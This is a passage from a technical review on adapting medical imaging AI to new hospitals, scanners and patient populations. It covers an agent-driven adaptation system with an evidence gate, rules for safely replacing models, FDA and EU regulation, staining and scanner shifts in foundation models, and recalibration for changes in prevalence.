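*MedAdaptAgent* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on harmful replacements. It describes a system that automates adaptation to a new site. A language model, GPT-5.2 in most tests, receives measurements of the original model and the local images. It then selects an experiment, such as training a new output layer or applying LoRA, and uses the result to select the next one. The language model can propose a replacement, but the replacement must pass a set of fixed rules called the Evidence Gate.

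When labels are available, the gate compares each candidate with the original model on each labelled case. It usually accepts the candidate only if the average gain is at least 0.005 and is above zero in at least 90% of 2,000 random resamples of those cases. When there are too few cases for this, the candidate must score at least 0.05 higher than the original.

#### Outlining structures

One experiment tested ten transfers of U-Net networks to new data. Some were between hospitals or scanners, and others were more extreme, such as from CT to MRI. The researchers counted a transfer as harmed if the Dice score on the test images fell at all.

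| Labelled images | Strategy | Average Dice score | Transfers harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keep the original | 0.483 | 0 of 10 |
| 0 | Four fixed label-free methods | 0.277 to 0.457 | 6 or 7 of 10 |
| 0 | MedAdaptAgent | 0.502 | 0 of 10 |
| 1 | Always fine-tune part of the network | 0.457 | 7 of 10 |
| 1 | MedAdaptAgent | 0.516 | 1 of 10 |
| 5 | Always fine-tune part of the network | 0.737 | 1 of 10 |
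| 5 | MedAdaptAgent | 0.694 | 0 of 10 |
| 20 | Always fine-tune part of the network | 0.697 | 1 of 10 |
| 20 | MedAdaptAgent | 0.774 | 0 of 10 |

Each of the four label-free methods, including entropy minimization, harmed most of the transfers. Choosing the model with the most confident predictions didn't help, as this replaced nine of the ten originals and five of the replacements were harmful. MedAdaptAgent avoided harm without labels mainly by keeping eight of the originals and replacing only two.

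With 20 labelled images, MedAdaptAgent improved on the original model in eight of ten transfers and kept the original in the other two. The average Dice score rose from 0.483 to 0.774, but 63% of that gain came from three transfers where the original had almost completely failed, scoring below 0.1. In the four transfers where the original already scored above 0.74, the average gain was only 0.03. A hospital whose model already works reasonably well can expect a gain closer to 0.03.

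When Gu and colleagues turned off training and used the 20 labels only to choose between models adapted without labels, the average Dice score fell from 0.774 to 0.527. With only one labelled image, however, fine-tuning on it harmed seven transfers, while using it to choose between ready-made candidates harmed one, by only 0.001.

#### Classifying images

Gu and colleagues tested classification on 13 transfers, using images that included retinal photographs, skin lesions, microscope slides and chest radiographs. The system had 12 labelled images for each transfer, except for one task with nine classes, which had 18. They ran each test with four random draws of the labelled images, giving 52 decisions.

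Choosing the candidate with the highest AUROC on the labelled images was harmful in 13 of the 52 decisions, even though the original model was among the candidates and won any ties. Requiring the same candidates to pass the gate reduced the number of harmful decisions to nine. It also reduced the largest loss of AUROC from 0.343 to 0.184 and raised the average AUROC from 0.827 to 0.839.

The fall from 13 to nine is weak evidence that the gate helps. The two rules must have differed in outcome on at least four decisions. Even if they differed on exactly four, all in the gate's favour, a result that one-sided would occur by chance 12.5% of the time. The four draws also reused the same 13 transfers, so the decisions were not independent.

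The selected method changed between draws of labelled images in 12 of the 13 transfers. In one draw, the adapted model selected using the 12 labelled chest radiographs had an AUROC of 0.617 on the test images, compared with 0.788 for the original model.

Gu and colleagues also compared MedAdaptAgent with simple fixed strategies, using one draw:

| Strategy | Average AUROC | Transfers harmed | Largest loss |
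|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 0.810 | 0 of 13 | None |
| Always fine-tune the output layer | 0.846 | 6 of 13 | 0.067 |
| Always fine-tune the whole network | 0.712 | 10 of 13 | 0.510 |
| MedAdaptAgent | 0.837 | 3 of 13 | 0.107 |

Fine-tuning only the output layer had the highest average, and its worst loss was smaller than MedAdaptAgent's, but it harmed twice as many transfers. A company supplying hundreds of hospitals might prefer the higher average, but a single hospital has only one transfer and may care more about the chance that its own model gets worse.

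The right choice can also differ between models at the same hospital. MedAdaptAgent was tested on three networks that detect cancer on microscope slides. It left one unchanged, which already had an AUROC of 0.931. For the second, it adjusted the colours of the images to match the original training data, which raised the AUROC from 0.981 to 0.997. It fine-tuned the output layer of the third, which raised the AUROC from 0.703 to 0.911.

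#### Limits of the study

For the two-dimensional outlining tasks, Gu and colleagues split the data by image rather than by patient, so slices from one person could be in both the training and the test data. This probably makes the adapted models look better than they would on new patients. The records for the classification tasks don't show how images were grouped by patient. The count of 20 labels leaves out the work of finding images that contained the structure of interest. The samples drawn for classification had equal numbers of each class, which is one of the assumptions that Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues criticized.

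Gu and colleagues set the gate's thresholds by judgement, so these thresholds don't guarantee any particular rate of harm. The gate also reuses the same labelled images for every candidate, which favours candidates that happen to do well on those images by chance.

For classification, the gate measures the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, while the final test measures AUROC, and one can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose the original model gives two diseased patients a 0.6 probability of disease and two healthy patients 0.5. Its AUROC is 1, and its average probability for the correct answer is 0.55. An adapted model gives the diseased patients 0.95 and 0.45, and the healthy patients 0.5 and 0.05. The average rises to 0.71, but the AUROC falls to 0.75 because the model ranks the healthy patient above the diseased one in one of the four diseased-healthy pairs.

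Most of the models in the study were small, conventional networks. Adaptation may harm a large foundation model with a linear probe less often, since the model's own weights don't change, but a 12-image test would be just as noisy.

### A rule for replacing the original

A hospital can use a stricter version of the same idea. Before testing, it writes down the smallest acceptable accuracy and fixes the threshold for each model. Then it follows these steps:

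1. Score the original and one adapted model on the same patients, none of whom supplied images for training or tuning.
2. Resample those patients a few thousand times and calculate the difference in AUROC each time. Replace the original only if the adapted model is ahead in at least 90% of the resamples.
3. Check that the adapted model's sensitivity and specificity both reach the minimum.
4. If the adapted model fails either check, keep the original, provided that the original reaches the minimum. If neither model does, use neither.

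The minimum matters because a hospital that compares an adapted model only with the original could accept one that has improved but is still useless. In one of Gu and colleagues' tests, a model for detecting prostate cancer had an AUROC of 0.479 at a new centre, and the best adaptation raised it only to 0.508, about the same as guessing. In another, 20 labelled MRI scans raised the Dice score of a model built for CT from zero to at most 0.23.

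With 10 or 20 diseased patients, step 3 can catch only gross failures. Showing specialist-level accuracy requires the much larger test described earlier.

#### What caution costs

A strict rule will also reject some models that are better than the original. The table shows how often each mistake would happen if the true difference in AUROC were 0.05. It assumes that the original's true AUROC is 0.80, the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the measured differences are normally distributed.

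| Test patients in each class | Worse model wins if the higher score decides | Worse model passes the 90% rule | Better model fails the 90% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 35% | 5% | 82% |
| 10 | 31% | 4% | 79% |
| 20 | 24% | 2% | 72% |
| 50 | 13% | 1% | 56% |
| 100 | 6% | Under 1% | 38% |

With ten patients in each class, the rule almost always prevents a harmful replacement, but it also rejects about four out of five useful improvements of this size. Larger improvements are easier to detect, so an adapted model whose AUROC was 0.15 higher would fail the rule much less often.

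In Gu and colleagues' experiments, this kind of check sometimes missed improvements. With five labelled images, always fine-tuning part of the network gave an average Dice score 0.043 higher than MedAdaptAgent's, and it made only one transfer worse, by 0.006. In a separate test on CT scans without contrast, an adapted model gained 0.028 on the two scans used for selection. The system required a gain of 0.05, so it kept the original model, which had a Dice score of 0.386. The adapted model was substantially better on the test scans.

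How cautious the hospital should be therefore depends on how well the original model works. If it already works well, missing an improvement does little harm, but replacing it with a worse model could do a lot. If it falls below the hospital's minimum, outperforming it is not enough, and the hospital must also show that the adapted model reaches that minimum. When the result is unclear in either case, labelling another 50 test patients will usually help more than trying another adaptation method.

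### What regulators require

If the model is part of a medical product, the hospital may not be allowed to change it, even if the adapted version performs better in the hospital's own tests.

#### United States

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It can get specific changes approved in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing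 and testing them, and their likely impact.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which this guidance replaced, describes in detail how such a plan could cover adaptation to one hospital. It allows for "local adaptations", which differ between sites, but the manufacturer should explain which local conditions justify them. The manufacturer should also compare the modified device with both the original and the most recent version, using test data that its developers can't access. If the modified device misses the criteria set in advance, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change.

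In one example from the 2024 document, the manufacturer of a patient monitor wants to reduce false alarms. The retrained model has to reduce them significantly while keeping its sensitivity within a fixed non-inferiority margin of the original model's. The document also includes questions about how the manufacturer will avoid overfitting to a test set it reuses, and whether it has a plan for returning to an earlier version.

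Under the guidance, test data should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data, which a single hospital would struggle to arrange alone. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer must follow its plan once the plan is authorized. If it departs from the plan, it may need a new submission and can face legal action.

The guidance is written for manufacturers and gives hospitals no separate way to retrain a product themselves. A hospital that wants a local version should ask the manufacturer whether its authorized plan covers one.

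#### European Union

In the European Union, the main rules are in the Medical Device Regulation. Anyone who modifies a device already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. This can include a hospital that fine-tunes a commercial product. A separate exemption allows hospitals to make devices for their own use under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs.

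The EU's AI Act will add further duties. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, an amendment adopted in June 2026 gave most medical devices that use AI until 2 August 2028 to comply. Until then, manufacturers need certification under the Medical Device Regulation but no separate assessment under the AI Act, as the certification body DQS explains.

The rules may change again before then. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) discusses a December 2025 proposal to move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, which would exempt them from most of its direct requirements. The May 2026 agreement did not include such an exemption, and MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports that devices remain subject to both sets of rules.

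#### A cleared product built on a foundation model

*Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, September 2026) reports that the FDA has cleared Chest XRay, a DeepHealth program that helps readers detect and locate abnormalities such as lung nodules and collapsed lungs. DeepHealth describes it as one of the first cleared products of its kind built from a foundation model.

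The clearance covers only DeepHealth's finished program, not other uses of the underlying foundation model or a version that a hospital has fine-tuned on its own radiographs. Hall's report doesn't mention a change control plan, so a hospital that wants to adapt the program would have to ask DeepHealth whether one exists and whether it allows local changes. The hospital can still test the unchanged program on its own patients.

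## What happens when the scanner or hospital changes

A model that passes a hospital's own test can still fail after the hospital replaces its scanner, or when a second hospital installs the model. In both cases the images change, even if the patients and their diseases stay the same.

### How equipment affects the image

A chest radiograph goes through several processing steps before it reaches a model, and hospitals may carry them out differently. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026) prepared 816,183 radiographs from seven collections. They corrected images in which black and white were reversed, resized every image to a fixed size, and rescaled the brightness to a range of 0 to 255. They then applied histogram equalization, which spreads the brightness levels more evenly.

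Even the rescaling can change how the same tissue looks. Suppose an area of lung has a raw brightness of 1,000 and the brightest pixel in the image is 2,500. After rescaling, the area has a brightness of 102. If a metal marker raises the brightest pixel to 4,000, the area's rescaled brightness is only 64. Histogram equalization would undo most of this difference, but if a hospital skips that step, the lungs in its images could be much darker than those the model learned from. The shape of the image also matters. In the study of the handheld ultrasound probe, squeezing tall images into a wide format tripled the error.

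Shrinking an image removes detail. If software reduces a 40 cm wide radiograph to 224 pixels across, each pixel covers 1.8 mm, and a 5 mm nodule spans fewer than three pixels. At 512 pixels, the nodule spans more than six. When Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues increased the resolution from 224 to 512 pixels, detection improved most for small lesions and for findings that depend on a sharp edge.

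MRI scanners have many settings, which differ between hospitals. In *Attention-guided deep learning for gestational age prediction using fetal brain MRI* (2022), Shen, Zheng and colleagues used scans from five hospitals. Stanford's scanners all came from GE, those at a Los Angeles hospital from Philips, and those at a Turkish hospital from Siemens. A typical scan in Los Angeles had 44 slices, each 3 mm thick, while scans at the other four typically had 20 to 26 slices, each 4 mm thick.

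In pathology, an image's colours depend on how the laboratory stained the slide as well as on the scanner. The standard stain, H&E, colours cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink, but laboratories differ in how strongly they apply it. For *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut thin sections from one tumour of each of 14 types. They sent 30 British hospital laboratories a section of each tumour to stain, then scanned the returned slides on three scanners. The measured colours grouped mainly by scanner, not by laboratory. Because a scanner can change how a stain looks, *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (2026) recommends that laboratories test the two together.

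### Recognizing the hospital instead of the disease

These differences do the most harm when they help a model predict the diagnosis during training. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) was an early demonstration. The networks in the study could identify which hospital a radiograph came from, which helped them predict the diagnosis because pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than another.

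Suppose a cancer centre supplies 80 images with a tumour and 20 without, and a general hospital supplies 20 with and 80 without. A model that labels every image from the cancer centre as positive and the rest as negative is right 80% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.80, even though it uses no evidence of a tumour. Testing it on a random fifth of the images, held back from training, wouldn't reveal the problem, because the hospital predicts the label in those images too.

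The problem shows up if the hospital calculates the AUROC separately for each source. This model gives every image from the same hospital the same score, so its AUROC within each hospital is 0.5. A hospital with several scanners can run the same check for each one.

Public collections can contain very strong clues of this kind. The Cancer Genome Atlas has slides from more than 140 institutions, but each of its site codes stands for one institution and one cancer type. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that the code alone is therefore enough to identify the cancer type.

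### Hospital signatures in foundation models

Pretraining on large, varied collections has not removed these signatures. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced a robustness index to measure them. Among the 50 images whose embeddings are closest to a given image, the index divides the number that share its cancer type by the number that share its medical centre. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, meaning that cancer type affected its embeddings more than medical centre did.

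*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Communications*, June 2026) extended this work with PathoROB, a benchmark covering 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. All 20 pathology foundation models tested had weaknesses. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, a classifier could identify the hospital from the embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a model classified clearly malignant tissue as normal with high confidence because the tissue came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

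Larger pretraining sets seem to make models more robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.692 between training set size and robustness in PathoROB. The models' scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and none was fully robust.

A model can still diagnose correctly when its embeddings reveal which hospital an image came from. According to *HERO* (2026), any model built on such embeddings inherits the hospital information. But a linear probe can give that information almost no weight if the hospital doesn't help predict the labels in its training set. In the staining study, a classifier built on CTransPath, a less robust foundation model, ranked among the top three for both accuracy and robustness to staining, so it seems to have compensated for its starting model.

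A hospital can reduce the risk by using equal numbers of normal radiographs and radiographs showing effusions from each machine, so that the machine gives no clue to the diagnosis.

Published rankings are only a rough guide to which starting model is most robust. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) tested 20 models with a newer measure, CRoMa, and found similar rankings on three benchmarks (correlation about 0.90). But the staining study found UNI2-h and H-Optimus-1 more robust than Virchow2, contrary to earlier reports. This may be because it varied only the stain, under four conditions, whereas medical centres also differ in scanners and tissue preparation.

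Chai and colleagues found more encouraging results with TITAN and UNI2-h (which they call UNI-v2). UNI2-h produces an embedding for each small piece of a slide, and TITAN produces one for the whole slide. Both models' embeddings grouped by diagnosis, with no visible grouping by staining laboratory, although UNI2-h's also formed subgroups by scanner. However, all the slides for each diagnosis came from a single tumour, so the grouping may reflect the individual tumour rather than the diagnosis.

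#### Removing the signature

Several groups have tried to remove the signature by further training. SPECTRA, described in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, trains LoRA corrections to give similar embeddings to images of the same spot of tissue under different stains and scanners. This needs no diagnoses, but someone has to prepare and scan the matching slides. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) further trains ten models. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, trained a variant of LoRA on strongly altered images and found fewer signs of the source dataset in the embeddings.

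Other methods correct either the embeddings or the colours of the images, without retraining the foundation model. Kömen and colleagues found that such corrections considerably reduced the risk of serious errors but did not eliminate it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that using both kinds together still left some loss of accuracy between medical centres. A hospital that applies one of these methods still has to test the result on its own images.

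### How much accuracy falls at a new hospital

The best overall estimate comes from Kelly and colleagues' review of deep learning in radiology. In the 77 studies that allowed the comparison, models performed 6% worse on average at an outside institution than on internal data. Results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, and the loss was 10% or less in 78% of the studies.

The true average may be worse. Kelly and colleagues suspect publication bias, since researchers whose models fail elsewhere may be less likely to publish. The average also combines different measures, including Dice scores and AUROCs. The studies date from 2015 to 2019, so they provide little evidence about today's foundation models.

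A 6-point fall in AUROC can matter a great deal in practice. If scores in healthy and diseased patients follow bell curves of equal width, a fall from 0.90 to 0.84 reduces sensitivity at 95% specificity from about 57% to 41%.

A model can also get worse without any change in AUROC. Suppose a new scanner raises every score by half a standard deviation. The ranking of patients stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.90. But at the old threshold, specificity falls from 95% to 87% and sensitivity rises from 57% to 75%. Among 1,000 healthy patients, false alarms increase from 50 to about 126. The hospital can correct this problem by choosing a new threshold, which takes far fewer labels than retraining.

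### Do foundation models transfer better?

#### Outlining lesions

Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, compared a small version of DINOv2, a model pretrained on everyday images, with U-Nets they trained from scratch. They adapted DINOv2 with LoRA and chose all settings without looking at any images from outside the training sources. The table gives Dice scores on images from the training sources and on the five most independent outside collections.

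| Task | Test images | Plain U-Net | Adapted DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel polyps | Training sources | 0.880 | 0.878 |
| Bowel polyps | CVC-ColonDB | 0.738 | 0.769 |
| Bowel polyps | ETIS | 0.632 | 0.698 |
| Breast lesions on ultrasound | Training source | 0.818 | 0.803 |
| Breast lesions on ultrasound | BrEaST | 0.655 | 0.713 |
| Breast lesions on ultrasound | BUS-UCLM | 0.632 | 0.705 |
| Skin lesions | PH2 | 0.917 | 0.925 |

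DINOv2 did no better on images similar to the training images, but it did better on all eight outside collections. However, one of the eight duplicates images from CVC-ColonDB, and two come from the same archive as the training images. Most results come from a single training run, and the lead on PH2 is small enough to be due to chance.

DINOv2's lead was larger with fewer training images. With 326 polyp images, it scored 0.050 higher than a second type of U-Net on familiar images and 0.135 higher on outside images. That is encouraging for a hospital with few labels, but the U-Nets had no pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show whether DINOv2 transfers better than an older network pretrained on photographs.

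The adapted model's one serious weakness was that it sometimes found no polyp, although every image contained one. This happened in 10 of the 380 CVC-ColonDB images, whereas the plain U-Net always marked something. With only 130 training images, DINOv2 missed the polyp completely in 58 of the CVC-ColonDB images and 38 of the 196 ETIS images. The second type of U-Net, trained on the same 130 images, did so only once.

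Most of the missed polyps were small. DINOv2 divides a 224×224-pixel image into 256 patches, so a polyp covering 1% of the image fills only two or three of them. Kutlusan and Li suggest this may explain the misses but did not test it directly. A hospital that needs to find small lesions should count complete misses separately, because the average Dice score can be good even when some polyps are missed entirely.

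#### Chest radiographs

Moutakanni, Bojanowski and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning*, pretrained RayDINO on 840,000 chest radiographs from the United States and Spain, without labels. They then left the model unchanged and trained small classifiers on its embeddings. With a classifier trained on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, RayDINO reached an AUROC of 0.783 on Brazilian radiographs, compared with 0.758 for the best competing model.

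On CheXpert itself, RayDINO scored 0.883, slightly behind another model's 0.889, so a hospital that chose the model with the best score on familiar images would have missed the one that transferred best. RayDINO had more than three times as many weights as any competitor, so its size may account for some of its lead in transfer.

Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues found small losses in performance when models were moved between American hospitals. They trained on radiographs from Boston and tested on two other collections. At 512 pixels, AUROC was 0.9 to 2.7 points lower than for a model trained on the target collection.

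DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2, had the highest AUROC on both outside collections, mostly because it was more accurate overall rather than more resistant to a change of hospital. It did not consistently lose less than a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. When both used the same transformer design, DINOv3 fell 1.2 points short of the locally trained model on one collection, and the ImageNet network fell 0.9 points short. Both fell 2.3 points short on the other.

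These losses may be small because the training set had 153,255 radiographs, nearly 2,000 times the example hospital's 80. A classifier trained on 80 radiographs is more likely to rely on features of one scanner.

#### Tumours under the microscope

Chai and colleagues used smaller training sets. They trained classifiers to distinguish the 14 tumour types using 835 slides from one London hospital, then tested the classifiers on 280 more slides from that hospital and 813 from a collection stained mostly by other hospitals. The same type of scanner digitized all the slides. The table gives average accuracy across the 14 types.

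| Model | Home slides | Mostly outside stains | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% | 6.2 |
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% | 6.3 |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% | 7.1 |
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% | 9.7 |
| CONCH | 91.1% | 73.7% | 17.4 |
| Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% | 17.5 |
| ResNet-50, not pretrained on pathology slides | 82.1% | 46.6% | 35.5 |

Every foundation model lost less accuracy than ResNet-50, but the size of the loss varied widely among them. CONCH and Virchow were about equally accurate on home slides, but CONCH was 12 points less accurate than Virchow on slides stained elsewhere. The home and outside slides also came from different patients, so staining may not explain the whole loss.

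In a second experiment, Chai and colleagues isolated the effect of the scanner by scanning the same 112 slides on three scanners. They trained a separate classifier on each set of scans and tested all three on images from one of the scanners. TITAN and UNI-v2 remained accurate whichever scanner supplied the training images. CONCH, Virchow and PRISM did noticeably worse when the training and test scanners differed. Virchow performed well when the laboratory changed but not when the scanner changed, so a hospital should test models under the kind of change it expects.

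### What local tuning recovers

#### Fetal brain scans

Shen and colleagues trained a network on Stanford scans to estimate a fetus's age from its brain. The network was pretrained on ImageNet photographs and was not a foundation model. They tested it at four other hospitals, then fine-tuned it on 20% of each hospital's scans and tested it on the rest. The hospitals had 156, 64, 25 and 189 scans, so fine-tuning used about 31, 13, 5 and 38.

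One version of the network used a single slice from each of three viewing directions, and another used three slices from each.

| Version | Error at Stanford | Error elsewhere before tuning | Reduction from tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slice per direction | 7.3 days | 9.2 to 16.0 days | 0.7 to 4.1 days |
| Three slices per direction | 6.7 days | 10.3 to 21.0 days | 0.5 to 4.6 days |

Tuning improved both versions at all four hospitals, even the one that supplied only five scans for tuning. That hospital had only 20 scans left for testing, so its result is imprecise. After tuning, the better version at each hospital still had an error of 8.4 to 12.9 days, compared with 6.7 days for the best version at Stanford.

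The hospitals differed in the age of the fetuses as well as in equipment. The median age was 30.6 weeks at Stanford and 24.6 weeks at the Cincinnati hospital, so some of the improvement may have come from adjusting to younger fetuses.

#### Chest radiographs at a Korean hospital

Khan, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large-Scale Public Data for Artificial Intelligence-Driven Chest X-Ray Analysis*, trained conventional networks on 17 public collections and tested them on 3,031 radiographs from a hospital in South Korea, with and without fine-tuning. They used ten-fold cross-validation, so each fine-tuned network learned from about 2,700 local images. The table gives results for EfficientNet, with the same thresholds before and after fine-tuning.

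| Finding | Cases | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Specificity before | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 1,312 | 84% | 97% | 91% | 96% |
| Pleural effusion | 422 | 70% | 78% | 74% | 91% |
| Tuberculosis | 318 | 8% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Mass | 69 | 41% | 48% | 74% | 96% |
| Pneumonia | 10 | 40% | 0% | 76% | 100% |

Fine-tuning helped greatly with tuberculosis. Before fine-tuning, the network detected only about 25 of the hospital's 318 cases (8%), compared with 89% of the cases in the public test images. With 318 cases, chance can't explain this difference, although Khan and colleagues suggest that such differences are due to small numbers of cases at the hospital.

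A more likely explanation is that the network had partly learned to recognize which collection an image came from. Three of the largest public collections had no radiographs labelled as tuberculosis, while a collection from Belarus had only radiographs with that label. Recognizing the collection would therefore have helped the network classify the public images but not the hospital's. The fixed threshold may also have contributed, since a network can rank patients reasonably well and still give them all low scores.

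Fine-tuning made the network useless for detecting pneumonia. With only ten cases among 3,031 images, it learned to label every patient negative, which gave it perfect specificity and zero sensitivity. As with the rare blood cells, average accuracy would barely show this failure, so a hospital should test the model on every finding it plans to use and keep the original model for any that the fine-tuned one detects less well.

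The gains also required far more labels than the example hospital has, and the study doesn't show how much of the improvement 80 images would have achieved.

#### Adding a few outside slides

Chai and colleagues tried a smaller correction, adding 121 slides from the mostly outside collection to the 835 home slides and retraining the classifiers. Accuracy on the outside stains improved significantly for UNI-v2, CONCH, Path Foundation and ResNet-50. It did not change significantly for TITAN, Virchow or PRISM, whose accuracy had fallen the least before retraining.

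The 121 slides came from many hospitals and covered 14 tumour types, an average of fewer than nine per type. The classifiers probably learned to ignore differences in staining, because so few slides could teach them little about any one laboratory's colours. A hospital group that wants a shared model could likewise collect a few slides from each member.

### Does tuning for one hospital reduce accuracy elsewhere?

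If a hospital's model gets worse on images from other hospitals, this could later affect its own patients, even if no other hospital uses the model. The hospital's next scanner may produce images that differ from its current ones as much as another hospital's do.

There is little direct evidence on medical images. After Chai and colleagues added the 121 slides, accuracy on the home slides fell slightly for UNI-v2, CONCH and Path Foundation. The drops could easily be due to chance, because the home test set had only 280 slides and one percentage point is about three slides. RETFound did much worse in France after fine-tuning on Indian photographs than on French ones. This doesn't show that fine-tuning lowered its accuracy, because RETFound could not make a diagnosis before it was fine-tuned.

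In Kumar and colleagues' experiments on everyday photographs, full fine-tuning distorted the model's features, which made it less accurate than a probe on unfamiliar images. Kutlusan and Li found a much smaller difference on polyps, with LoRA's Dice score on the outside collections only 0.001 to 0.013 higher than that of full fine-tuning. They used smaller training steps for the early layers during full fine-tuning, which may have limited the damage. In an earlier run without this precaution, full fine-tuning looked clearly worse.

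The safest option is to leave the foundation model unchanged and store a separate probe or LoRA correction for each hospital. Tuning for one hospital then can't affect another. This works only if the software has a record of where each image came from, and a new scanner still needs its own test.

#### Mixing hospitals in the training set

A shared model can learn from several hospitals at once. Khan and colleagues compared training on 5,000 images per finding from one public collection with training on 1,250 per finding from each of four collections. For pneumothorax, the AUROC was 0.900 with the mixture and 0.863 with the best single collection. For effusion, it was 0.857 with the mixture and 0.848 with the best single collection.

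The comparison favours the mixture because the test images came from the same pool of public collections. Training on four of those collections covered more of the equipment used in the test. A fairer test would exclude all of one hospital's images from training, measure accuracy on them, and repeat this for each hospital.

Mixing images from different hospitals can also create a shortcut, as in the cancer centre example, so each hospital should contribute both positive and negative images, preferably in similar proportions.

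#### Averaging the weights

Another option is to combine the original model with the fine-tuned one by averaging their weights:

θ = (1 − α) × θ(original) + α × θ(fine-tuned)

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. For two linear probes on the same embeddings, this averages their scores before they are converted to probabilities. If the original gives an image a score of 2 and the tuned probe gives it 1, the average at α = 0.5 is 1.5.

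Deep networks are not linear, so averaging two models' weights doesn't average their outputs, and the combined model could be worse than either. The method also needs an original model that already performs the task. None of these medical studies tested it, so a hospital should treat an averaged model as one more candidate to compare with the original.

#### Preparing for a new scanner

A pathology laboratory that is replacing its scanner can measure the effect directly by scanning the same slides on both machines. If the average embedding is μ_old on the old scanner and μ_new on the new one, it can correct each new embedding v:

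v′ = v − (μ_new − μ_old)

Because both averages come from the same slides, differences in disease can't distort the correction. The correction removes only a constant shift, so the laboratory should also check how many diagnoses change between the two scans of each slide.

A radiology department can't image the same patients on both the old and new machines, since repeating radiographs would expose them to extra radiation. It can keep the old machine in use for a few weeks and compare the model's scores on similar groups of patients, one imaged on each machine. A sudden change in the share of patients flagged would be a warning, but the department would need labelled images from the new machine to find out whether the model is missing more disease.

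## What happens when the patients differ

A hospital's patients can differ from those its model was adapted on even if the scanner stays the same. Disease prevalence affects how often a positive result is correct but not how well the model ranks patients. Sensitivity and specificity depend on how severe the disease is and whether patients have other diseases that resemble it. Differences in age, sex or race can make a model less accurate for one group while its average accuracy barely changes. All of these can also change gradually at a single hospital, and staff may not notice.

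### Prevalence

Take a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 1,000 patients of whom 20% have the disease. The model correctly flags 180 of the 200 patients with the disease and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 without it, so 180 of its 260 alarms (69%) are correct. At a prevalence of 2%, it flags 18 of 20 patients with the disease and 98 of 980 without it, and only 16% of its alarms are correct. If p is the prevalence, the share of correct alarms, called the positive predictive value, is:

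PPV = Se × p / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

The AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, so it is the same in both settings.

Raising the threshold to lower the number of false alarms can greatly reduce sensitivity. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, making half of the alarms correct at 2% prevalence requires a specificity of 98.7%, which reduces sensitivity from 90% to 63%.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) measured these effects on 30 medical image classification tasks. The researchers varied the mix of classes in the test images from equal numbers to a ratio of ten to one. The models' probabilities became less accurate as the mix moved away from the original, and thresholds tuned on the original mix no longer suited the new one. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, changed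 by up to 0.46. Only one of 53 published papers that used the same datasets mentioned recalibration.

### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities to fit new patients. The usual method works on the log odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

logit(new probability) = a + b × logit(old probability)

The simplest version keeps the slope b at 1 and changes only the intercept a. If nothing but prevalence has changed, the hospital can calculate the intercept without labelling any images:

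a = logit(new prevalence) − logit(training prevalence)

The example hospital trained its classifier on 40 radiographs with an effusion and 40 without, but perhaps only 5% of the radiographs in its archive show one. Correcting for this difference shifts the intercept by −2.94, which changes a predicted probability of 0.9 to 0.32. If the true prevalence were 10%, the corrected probability should be 0.50, so a poor estimate of prevalence can cause a large error.

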